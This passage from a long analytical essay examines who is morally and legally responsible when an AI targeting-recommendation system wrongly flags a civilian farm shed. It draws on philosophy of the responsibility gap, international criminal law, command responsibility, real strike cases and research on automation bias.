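Different people hold the information needed for this calculation. The developer knows the two error rates from its own tests. The deployer can know roughly how rare launchers are, because its intelligence staff estimate how many the enemy has. The commander may see only "98%" on a screen or in a briefing, and would naturally take it to mean that 98 alerts in 100 are right. If the commander approved ten strikes on alerts that nobody had checked, about seven would hit something other than a launcher.

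Nobody could have listed the 198 wrong flags in advance, but the deployer could have estimated their number before the model raised its first alert. That estimate is enough to show that nobody should strike on an alert alone. Suppose a drone crew then looks at each flagged object and has the same error rates as the model. The crew would confirm 81 of the 90 launchers and about 4 of the 198 other objects, so about 95% of the confirmed targets would be real. This holds only if the crew's mistakes are independent of the model's. A crew that also treated earth banks as a sign of launchers would repeat many of the model's errors.

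The calculation assumes that the objects in the region resemble those in the test. In a district full of earth banks, the farm-shed model would wrongly flag far more objects than its tests suggested. Nobody could have foreseen how many more, because nobody had measured it, but anyone who knew that the tests included no farmland could have foreseen that the measured rates might not apply there.

An error rate also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Wrongly flagging an empty barn and wrongly flagging a full school count equally towards the 2%. Marino and Tamburrini point out that a branch of learning theory can sometimes guarantee, with high probability, that a system will make few errors, but that those few may still be disastrous.

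If blame required foreseeing the particular harm, as some philosophers think, it would be hard to blame anybody for taking risks with strangers' lives. A driver who runs red lights has no idea whom they will hit, and few people would accept that as an excuse. Foreseeing a kind of error is still not enough for blame, because some risks are worth taking. (Courts apply their own tests of foreseeability to commanders and to firms, which later sections cover.)

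### Answering for the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich drew a similar distinction in 2019, about control instead of knowledge. Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would follow from some order the commander could give and would not happen without that order. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a large area does not control whether it bombs one particular building, because in a slightly different situation the same order would have led it elsewhere. But the commander does control whether anyone in the area is exposed to the weapon. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk, and that this provides part of the basis for holding the commander responsible.

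With a decision-support system, each strike needs the commander's approval. The commander decides whether the army hits the shed, and so controls that particular outcome, provided there is time for a real decision. This leaves little force in the objection that responsibility for a risk is less than responsibility for twelve deaths. The objection relies on the fact that a commander who took the same risk and happened to hit a real launcher would be just as responsible for taking it.

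In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that Sparrow's example of child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. When the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, armed abducted children, its leader Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the competence to use it, such as by giving a learner driver the keys and leaving them alone.

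Their own account uses an engineering idea, the tolerance level, which is how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, its cost and who bears the risk of failure. A bridge may have to carry vehicles of up to five tons and survive ordinary floods. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, possibly nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere.

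Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to weapons. Public authorities must set the tolerance level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must keep to the permitted conditions of use. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame, although somebody may still owe compensation. They deny that this gap in blame makes the weapon wrong to use.

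Whether anyone is to blame depends on how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 but raises the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000. Many people would object to the second policy even though it saves more lives, because it puts some people in greater danger to protect others. A weapon that spares one side's soldiers by endangering the other side's civilians is open to the same objection.

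Simpson and Müller therefore require that civilians face less risk than they would from an army without the weapon, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If both conditions hold, everybody is safer, though soldiers gain most. Miller reached a compatible conclusion in 2025, arguing that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons does not necessarily rule out their use under some restricted conditions.

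These conditions are stricter than they may look because they concern the total risk to civilians, and a system that speeds up targeting can increase the number of strikes. If it halves wrongful deaths per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilians face 50% more risk. Whether a given system reduces the risk is also an empirical question, and for Maven the answer is in dispute.

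The farm shed case is closer to the overloaded bridge than to the freak flood, because the army used the model in conditions that nobody had tested. However, nobody had turned the testers' note about farmland into a limit on where the army could use the system, so there was no equivalent of a weight limit sign on the bridge.

### Sharing blame along the chain of command

Sparrow considers each candidate in turn, looking for one who could bear all the responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), Schulzke replied that the problem can be solved within the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people at different levels.

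A case from the Iraq war shows how this works with human soldiers. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman describes Steven Green, an American private who planned the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl with three others from his platoon. Green also shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had let him enlist despite several criminal convictions, and before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that his superiors were to blame for keeping him on duty, and that this does not reduce Green's own blame.

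Schieman treats an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool, so the people who assign it a task must know what it can't do. New technology demands more foresight and competence from commanders. Green himself had warned his superiors. In the farm-shed case, the warning was in an annex that the configuring unit hadn't read.

One objection to this reply is that if a machine took Green's place, his superiors would still be to blame for negligence, but nobody would be to blame for murder, as Green was. This may be a problem in the case of Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers on purpose. It isn't one in the case of the farm shed, because no person or machine set out to kill farm workers. A careful human analyst who misread the picture wouldn't have been a murderer either.

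*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, separates the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. Responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide, so each person's share does not shrink as more people become involved. Oimann also warns against a common shortcut in replies to Sparrow, because showing that an engineer is responsible for a bad design doesn't show who is responsible for using it. The integrator's failure to test on banks without launchers therefore doesn't settle whether the commander is responsible.

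To share responsibility in practice, we need to know what each person did. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds that the order of events matters, since people often develop software for one setting and others later use it in another. If the integrator had known that the army would move the launcher model to farmland, it would have borne more responsibility.

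### Several gaps, some of them tolerable

Critics and defenders of the idea of a responsibility gap often mean different things by it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear. One can therefore respond to an apparent gap by finding another responsible person or by asking whether the feeling is sound. After twelve deaths, people expect someone to be seriously at fault, but if a chain of small failures caused the deaths, there may be no such person.

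Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps and think Matthias described only one, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. The other three concern moral accountability (people's ability to explain their conduct to one another), public accountability (officials' ability to explain decisions to the public) and active responsibility (whether people recognise their duties and act on them beforehand). Closing one gap may leave the others open. A court could convict the commander in the farm-shed case without the families ever getting an explanation of why the army mistook a shed for a launcher. Coeckelbergh argues that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it, whether or not anybody is to blame. The unread annex is an example of a gap in active responsibility, which better procedures could have closed before the strike.

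Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but doubt that they matter much. According to Oimann's survey, Patrick Taylor Smith argues that human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody answers, so the problem isn't new. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. John Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody and handing over the decision spares a person the burden of making it. His argument does not fit the farm shed case, where the commander faced a factual question that could have been answered with a drone.

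In 2025, Oimann and Tollon argued in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the dispute repeats an older one about the role of resentment and similar reactions in responsibility. The two theories of blame described earlier lead to different questions about the farm shed. Someone who agrees with Schlick will ask whose conduct a sanction could improve, and the integrator, the testers and the configuring unit are all candidates. Someone who agrees with Strawson will ask whether anyone showed disregard for the people in the shed, so the commander's refusal to wait 40 minutes matters more.

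### Move 37

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson raises the most serious challenge to blaming a commander who has the final say. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game shocked the commentators. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, said afterwards that humans never play such a move because it is bad. The move turned out to be decisive, and AlphaGo won the game and the series.

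Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and gives several reasons for it. AlphaGo had practised against itself on a scale no human could match. It also maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a move with a 90% chance of a narrow win over one with an 89% chance of a crushing win. Human players like a large margin, partly because it is a useful, though sometimes misleading, sign that they are winning.

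Simpson expects software that recommends military plans to behave similarly. It might propose sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry because, according to its data, few enemy soldiers are nearby and a tank could take a key bridge before the enemy digs in. The plan may just look reckless to the commander. But commanders who reject every plan that looks wrong to them will also reject those that would have surprised the enemy, and much of the advantage comes from those plans. A recommendation that a commander would have thought of anyway adds little. So surprise alone can't be a reason to reject a plan.

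It also gives the commander no reason to accept one. The plan is bad by the usual standards, so the commander can't judge it on its merits and must rely on the system's general record. Simpson points out that establishing this record is mainly the job of the institutions that tested and approved the system. If the commander uses the system as instructed and the plan fails, any blame falls mainly on those institutions. Nobody may be to blame, provided the expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people.

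Simpson thinks time pressure can excuse a person in the same way. A sailor might have to hold down a button while a ship's defences engage 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds. The sailor would formally approve every shot but have no time to judge any of them, and Simpson says making the sailor take the blame would be exploitative.

The conclusion also applies to ordinary recommendations. Once an institution has vouched for the system, a commander who follows its advice deserves neither blame for its failures nor praise for its successes. Simpson expects this to end the tradition of the heroic general.

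Simpson considers the objection that patients may reasonably refuse a treatment no doctor can explain, even if it works better, because the risk is theirs to take. Simpson replies that commanders take risks with other people's lives, so they have a duty to follow the system's plans if the army knows that those plans achieve its aims at less risk to soldiers and civilians.

However, a system's overall record is a poor guide to its surprising recommendations. Suppose a system makes 950 ordinary recommendations, of which 98% are good, and 50 surprising ones, of which only half are good. Its overall record is 956 good recommendations out of 1,000, or about 96%. Testers could measure the difference by asking human planners what they would do and keeping a separate score for the cases where the system disagrees. AlphaGo could estimate how unusual its own move was, so planning software might be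 able to warn a commander when a recommendation is unusual. Simpson also concedes that training never fully reproduces a real enemy, who adapts. Even a good record on surprising recommendations may therefore not last.

The argument is weaker still for recommendations about what something is. "There is a launcher beside that bank" is a claim about the present that a commander can check without understanding how the model reached it, whereas nobody could confirm that move 37 was good until the game had played out. A commander who can't see a launcher has a reason to send the drone, which would confirm the launcher if it were real. In the farm-shed case, Simpson's argument moves much of the blame for trusting the score to the people who approved the system for farmland. It does not excuse striking without looking, unless the danger that a launcher would fire within those 40 minutes justified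 the hurry.

Moving blame up to institutions also gives commanders less reason to check recommendations themselves. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the more immediate danger is that commanders may use such systems as an excuse for giving up their own judgement. Filler links this tendency to competition with technologically capable rivals, above all China, which leads American forces to treat speed as necessary for survival. A commander under that pressure could cite the system's record as a reason not to wait for the drone.

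## When is a commander guilty of acting on a wrong recommendation?

The strike on the farm shed needed one officer's approval. Other people built, tested and configured the system, but only the commander could refuse the strike, which is the simplest reason to hold the commander responsible. Filler adds a reason from naval tradition. Under US Navy Regulations, a captain is responsible for the ship even while asleep. If the crew negligently causes a collision, the navy relieves the captain of command for failing to build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler argues that a commander who delegates a task to a subordinate or to software likewise keeps responsibility for it. He sees no ethical difference between trusting an algorithm without question and ordering fire on an unverified report.

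Refusing to use such software would not free a commander from this burden. Filler says that if an AI tool would kill fewer civilians than a slower human process, an officer who rejects it to avoid moral risk accepts preventable deaths.

But relieving a captain of command is not a criminal punishment, and an officer can deserve it without having had the guilty mind that a crime requires.

### The duty to check the target

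The main rule on checking targets is article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions.

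The commander decides on the attack, so the commander is personally responsible for making sure that someone has verified the target. The model's score is only one piece of evidence. The ICRC notes that the law calls for decisions that take account of information from all available sources. In the farm-shed case, those sources included the operator, who could see a long roof and no launcher.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Sending an available drone is practicable unless the delay is too dangerous. Suppose that one real launcher in ten would fire within the 40 minutes. If the commander believes that 98% of alerts are right, waiting seems to carry a 9.8% chance of letting a launcher fire, and striking at once a 2% chance of hitting something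 else. If only 31% are right, as in the earlier example of a region with few launchers, those chances are about 3% and 69%. A full comparison would also weigh how many people each outcome might kill, but the commander still can't sensibly decide whether to wait without knowing how often alerts in that district are right, and asking takes much less than 40 minutes.

Faster software leaves a commander more time to check a recommendation. How long the commander can wait before acting depends on what the enemy might do in the meantime, and a quicker alert uses up less of that time. The law professor Chris Jenks, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), describes Project Convergence, a US military trial in which four AI algorithms and new networks cut the time from detecting a threat to launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

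The duty also requires commanders to know something about the system. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, thinks the duty to take constant care to spare civilians implicitly requires commanders to understand how their weapons work, although the law of armed conflict does not expressly say so. A commander needs to know enough to tell whether a system suits the situation. In the farm-shed case, asking whether anyone had tested the model on farmland might have been enough.

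However, Spadaro points out that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. The failure can make the state responsible, but a prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind to convict the commander of a war crime.

### Hindsight and honest mistakes

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating across Finnmark, in northern Norway. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he ordered his troops to devastate the region and force out its population, but the Soviet advance never came. In 1948 a tribunal of American judges acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. The judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal, according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making*.

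Under this "Rendulic rule", a prosecutor could not use the engineers' later discovery about the earth bank against the farm-shed commander. But courts also consider information that was reasonably available at the time, even if the officer never looked at it. The testers' annex was in the configuring unit's files. If the commander could have obtained it with a phone call, he or she is in a weaker position than if the army had kept it secret.

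A commander who believes a shed is a launcher has made a mistake of fact. Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows this as a defence only if the mistake means that the defendant lacked the mental state that the crime requires. Someone who sincerely believes that a target is military does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief is careless. Read literally, the article therefore allows the defence even when the mistake is unreasonable, as long as it is honest.

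*Honest Errors?*, a book on the Rendulic case, takes the stricter view that a mistake must also be objectively reasonable to count as a defence, according to the description published by the bookseller Akademika. It questions the precedent too, because newly found documents cast doubt on whether Rendulic thought the destruction was necessary.

Under the stricter view, the outcome depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the targeting software. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) frame the question this way in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* and say the answer may depend on the system's known limitations. It was fairly reasonable to rely on the launcher model near enemy bases, where nearly all its alerts had been right, but less reasonable to rely on it without checking in a farming district. Even if a court accepts unreasonable mistakes, it may doubt that a very unreasonable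 one was sincere.

A commander might also deliberately avoid learning about a system's faults, for example by telling staff not to pass on test reports. Many legal systems treat this wilful blindness as knowledge. The legal scholar Piątkowski notes that the final text of the Rome Statute leaves out wilful blindness, so it is uncertain whether the International Criminal Court could convict on that basis.

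### How much the commander had to know

Article 8 of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. As Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), ICC judges held in 2008 that this crime requires direct intent, meaning civilians must be the intended target. The farm-shed commander meant to destroy a launcher, so he or she did not commit this crime.

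For most other crimes, article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge, and a person who is aware that a result will occur "in the ordinary course of events" counts as intending it. Spadaro cites a 2014 appeal judgment holding that this requires virtual certainty. A commander who knows that only 31% of alerts are right expects to be wrong more often than not, but isn't virtually certain that any particular target is wrong. But if the commander approves ten strikes on such alerts, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten hit launchers is less than 1 in 100,000. The commander can then be virtually certain of hitting at least one wrong target without knowing which. No court has had to decide whether that is enough for intent, and it may not be, since prosecutors normally charge particular attacks.

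A different crime could apply if the commander had known about the farm workers but still believed that a launcher stood next to the shed. The attack would then have had a military target, and the charge would be launching it knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. Judges would have to weigh twelve expected deaths against the value of destroying a launcher that might be about to fire.

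The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as a sufficient state of mind for the crime of attacking civilians. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking civilians "wilfully", and the judges read this to include recklessness but not mere negligence. If a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a fighter.

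Heller (2023) also notes that recklessness is sometimes enough for guilt under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A national court that applied this standard could convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit. But Galić's forces attacked civilians deliberately, so his case only weakly supports convicting an officer who was sincerely looking for a launcher.

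It is also unclear how specific the commander's awareness of the risk has to be. Everybody knows that software makes mistakes. Zamani writes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the lawyer Jonathan Kwik calls decisions based on such vague awareness "generic risk-taking". Kwik recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders understand a system's actual limits. This would also make it easier to convict those who ignored what they had learned.

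Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed. It is normally not enough for a war crime, but national military law can punish it. American military law punishes dereliction of duty through neglect and negligent homicide. British military law punishes an officer who performs a duty negligently.

Such cases do not always reach a court. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American pilot over Afghanistan, mistook gunfire from a Canadian training exercise for an attack. A controller told him to hold fire, but he said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers. The air force charged him with involuntary manslaughter, then dropped the charges and found him guilty of dereliction of duty without a trial. It reprimanded him and took about $5,700 of his pay.

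The table below varies what the farm-shed commander had been told. In each version the commander approves the strike without waiting for more information.

| What the commander had been told | Intent or knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score was 0.94, and earlier alerts had nearly all been right | No | Unlikely | Arguable, because a drone was free |
| The operator could also see a long roof and no launcher | No | Arguable | Probably |
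| Nobody had tested the system on farmland, and most alerts in the district had been wrong | No, because an error was likely but not virtually certain | Probably | Yes |
| A drone had already shown farm workers in the shed and no launcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third version, the commander knows the target is probably wrong and strikes anyway, yet would probably escape conviction at the ICC. The choice of standard therefore matters most for officers who know their software is unreliable. Commanders also have a perverse incentive to learn less about a system, because recklessness is harder to prove when they know less.

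Once a commander knows about one mistaken strike, it is harder to claim that the next was unforeseeable. Jenks imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. If the commander knows this and sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings, the commander becomes criminally liable because the later errors were foreseeable. Spadaro similarly argues that the first malfunction may not be a war crime by anyone, but it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. They may then have to stop using the system until someone has corrected it.

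This works only if the army finds out about the first mistake. If nobody visits the farm and the army records the strike as a destroyed launcher, the next commander sees an even better track record. A reviewer of *Honest Errors?*, quoted by the Asser Institute, agrees that courts should not use hindsight but says it should be used in the war room, because learning from mistakes will save lives.

### What followed Kunduz and Kabul

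Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how armed forces have dealt with such mistakes. In both cases people, not a trained model, misidentified the target.

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved off its planned course to avoid a missile threat, and its targeting system pointed the crew to an open field. They then chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The hospital was on a no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without the list.

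The military's investigation concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but had not committed a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command, and none faced criminal charges. Under the recklessness standard from Galić's case, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustified risk.

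On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken water containers for explosives. Scharf and Bazzy attribute the error to over-reliance on data. An air force review attributed it to confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

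In the farm-shed case, a commander who waits for the drone has a better legal defence, but the people in the shed are safer only if the drone's crew looks at the site with an open mind. In Kabul, eight hours of drone surveillance did not prevent the mistake, because the analysts took what they saw as confirming what they already believed.

### Command responsibility and its limits

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for not preventing atrocities by his troops. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if they had effective control over subordinates who committed crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to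 prevent or punish them.

The farm-shed commander personally approved the strike, so a court would normally examine that act directly. Command responsibility would be more relevant to, for example, a brigade commander whose officers kept approving strikes on unchecked alerts. Some lawyers want to treat the software itself as the subordinate, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and would let a prosecutor convict a commander who never realised the system was unreliable. Spadaro considers and rejects this idea for autonomous weapons, for reasons that apply at least as strongly to software that only makes recommendations.

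**Effective control** is the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes. An ICC trial chamber listed signs of it in its 2016 judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader later acquitted on appeal. They include the power to issue orders, promote and discipline people, and withdraw forces. The lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that people have similar control over autonomous weapons, since they can replace or withdraw the weapons or limit where they operate. Spadaro replies that this is true of every weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. Soldiers' training also relies on common sense and a basic morality, which software lacks.

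Zamani thinks the "should have known" standard becomes doubtful when commanders do not understand the systems they use, but a commander can ask for a model's error rate without understanding its inner workings. The greater difficulty is that the standard concerns knowledge of crimes by subordinates, and a wrong score is not a crime.

A commander can limit a model to certain regions or take it out of service, but cannot discipline it or send it to court. Spadaro argues that the commander therefore lacks effective control over the model in the required sense, because effective control includes the ability to punish a subordinate in at least some circumstances.

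A superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to, and a crime requires a guilty mind, which software doesn't have. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the harmful act alone should be enough, because a superior can still be guilty when a human subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptions for particular people, whereas no machine can form a guilty mind.

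The same requirement can also protect the superiors of human operators. If the farm-shed operator honestly believed the alert and committed no crime, the operator's superior has no crime to answer for. A whole unit can therefore be careless without anyone in it being guilty of a war crime. Spadaro thinks the doctrine is still useful as a guide to what superiors must do, such as training operators to recognise a system's faults, limiting where and when they use it, and requiring reports after each attack.

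### Treating software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts adapt command responsibility by treating decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". They focus on Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Gospel suggested buildings as targets, and Lavender scored people on how closely they resembled members of armed groups. Press reports said Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 mistakes.

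A commander's traditional duties are to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, Scharf and Bazzy interpret training as designing, testing and updating the system to comply with the law of armed conflict. Intervening means monitoring the system and being able to override it. They accept that nobody can discipline a program, so any punishment would fall on the people behind it. Commanders would also have to seek out reasonably available information rather than simply accept assurances.

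They would apply the doctrine well beyond officers in the field. In their view, whoever chooses the training data or sets an alert threshold exercises a kind of command over the system, so developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. In the farm-shed case, prosecutors could consider charging the integrator's engineers for not testing the model on banks without launchers, the procurement officer for relying on the 98.5% figure, and the configuring unit for not reading the annex.

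Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly contributed to its use as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The court found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to an attack on a village, including by supplying weapons, although he had not carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare that contribution to building or deploying a system that carries a known risk of unlawful strikes.

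The comparison is strained because Katanga helped a group of people knowing that they intended to commit crimes. The people in the farm-shed case did not share a criminal purpose, and software has no purpose that anyone could know about. Zamani draws almost the opposite lesson from Katanga's case, that it confirms the ICC will not convict people for merely accepting a risk.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake proposed it for lethal autonomous weapons, based on a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal that makes members of a criminal group liable for foreseeable crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine still requires foreseeability, that critics call it guilt by association, and that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it. Strict liability would also require changes to the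 Rome Statute, while their approach would need only flexible interpretation by judges.

That flexibility is itself a problem. Article 22 of the Rome Statute prohibits judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. A defence lawyer would argue that calling software a subordinate is exactly such an analogy. The proposal also stretches the idea of command. A procurement officer may have signed the contract two years earlier and have no power to withdraw the system. (Whether programmers can be guilty of war crimes under the existing rules is a separate question.)

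Convicting the commander may also be unfair. Jenks points out that by the time a system reaches a commander, other people have decided how much risk of error to accept, perhaps more than that commander would. In the farm-shed case, the configuring unit set the alert threshold at 0.90. The American lawyer Rebecca Crootof, whom Spadaro quotes, thinks it would be unjust to convict commanders for a machine's actions that they could neither predict nor punish. The objection is weaker if the commander could have asked for an error rate, but a war crime conviction is still a severe punishment for failing to ask.

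The proposal's main advantage is that it would give engineers and officers a reason to investigate a system's faults. If guilt requires knowledge, they are safer when they don't investigate, and the configuring unit benefits from having left the annex unread. A "should have known" standard would remove that benefit. But national offences of negligence can provide the same incentive without treating software as a soldier or calling a careless officer a war criminal, provided that armies use them.

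Courts can judge one of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples under the existing rules, without new doctrine. In late 2023 Israel used an AI tool that analysed intercepted calls to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool had located the intended target, so whether the strike was a crime depends on what the officers knew about the civilian toll and how they weighed it.

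### Are unpunished mistakes inevitable?

Heller, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts that nobody will be criminally liable for some of their errors, but argues that this is no reason to prohibit them unless they widen the existing gap in liability. A human soldier who kills civilians through a genuine mistake is not guilty of a war crime either. Heller's examples are a bombardier whose bombs drift into a civilian area on an unexpected wind, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance believing it to be a tank, and a drone operator who attacks mourners at a funeral believing them to be Taliban fighters.

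Heller also thinks a conviction can be easier when many people are involved, because only one of them needs a guilty mind. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it may have, and could then be guilty of aiding the crime. In the farm-shed case, however, the relevant knowledge was divided among several people, and a court can't combine their knowledge to make one guilty mind.

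In reply, Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. The law of war crimes mainly covers intended harm, governments often lack the will to pursue unintended harm, and many people assume that some mistakes are unavoidable. Bo cites the lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst feels that the commander forced a low casualty estimate, while the commander believes the information was good. Calling the result a "mistake" may conceal faults in the whole process.

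Bo also rejects the comparison between human errors and machine errors. Armies mostly use people and software together, so an error can start with a person who labels pictures, pass through the model and shape a commander's choice. Kwik, whom Bo cites, calls a human mistake a "forced error" when earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. The farm-shed commander's mistake was partly forced, since the commander had reason to trust the alerts, but it was not inevitable, because the drone was available.

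Bo expects criminal law to rely less on intent and more on failures of supervision and on foreseeable risk. This is still a prediction, because when Bo wrote, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. In some aviation accidents, Bo notes, the pilot still got the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying, and courts could make the same mistake with commanders.

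Heller is right that a genuine mistake has the same legal effect whether a person or a model made it. But there may be much better evidence of recklessness when the mistake came from a model. Armies rarely measure how often a particular analyst is wrong, whereas developers routinely measure a model's error rate. If the army records that rate for the region where it uses the model and gives it to the commander, a prosecutor can show what the commander knew. This supports Bo's view that the gap can shrink, but only if courts accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt and armies keep the records.

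In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers Bo's point about people and software working together. Heller agrees that people tend to trust machines too much, but says this causes harm only when the machine is wrong. When it is right, the greater danger is that a person will ignore it. Heller concludes that people should stay involved if we cannot trust the machines, but not if we can. That test is hard to apply to the launcher model, which was reliable near the enemy's bases and unreliable on farmland, and nothing on the commander's screen showed the difference.

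## How well can people check what a model recommends?

Blaming the farm-shed commander assumes that a more careful officer would have noticed the mistake. The evidence on whether people notice such mistakes is thin, and much of it comes from trainees rather than officers in combat. In two experiments, trainee officers mostly relied on what they saw themselves, even when a supposed AI adviser disagreed. In real operations, people have trusted incorrect information from machines and have also misread information that was correct. People seem to check a model's recommendation best when they have time and some evidence that doesn't come from the model.

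### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which somebody acts on wrong advice, as the farm-shed commander did, and errors of omission, in which somebody does nothing because the machine raised no alert. For example, the model might not flag a real launcher in a wood with no earth bank nearby, and an operator who looked only at alerts would then miss it.

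Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. For example, an officer might overrule software that has correctly marked a building as a school, and order a strike that kills the children inside.

Reliable machines encourage automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Besides laziness, one reason is that checks rarely find a mistake. If one alert in 100 is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, an operator needs, on average, nearly 17 hours of checking to find one mistake. The farm-shed operator had seen nearly every earlier alert turn out to be right.

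### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

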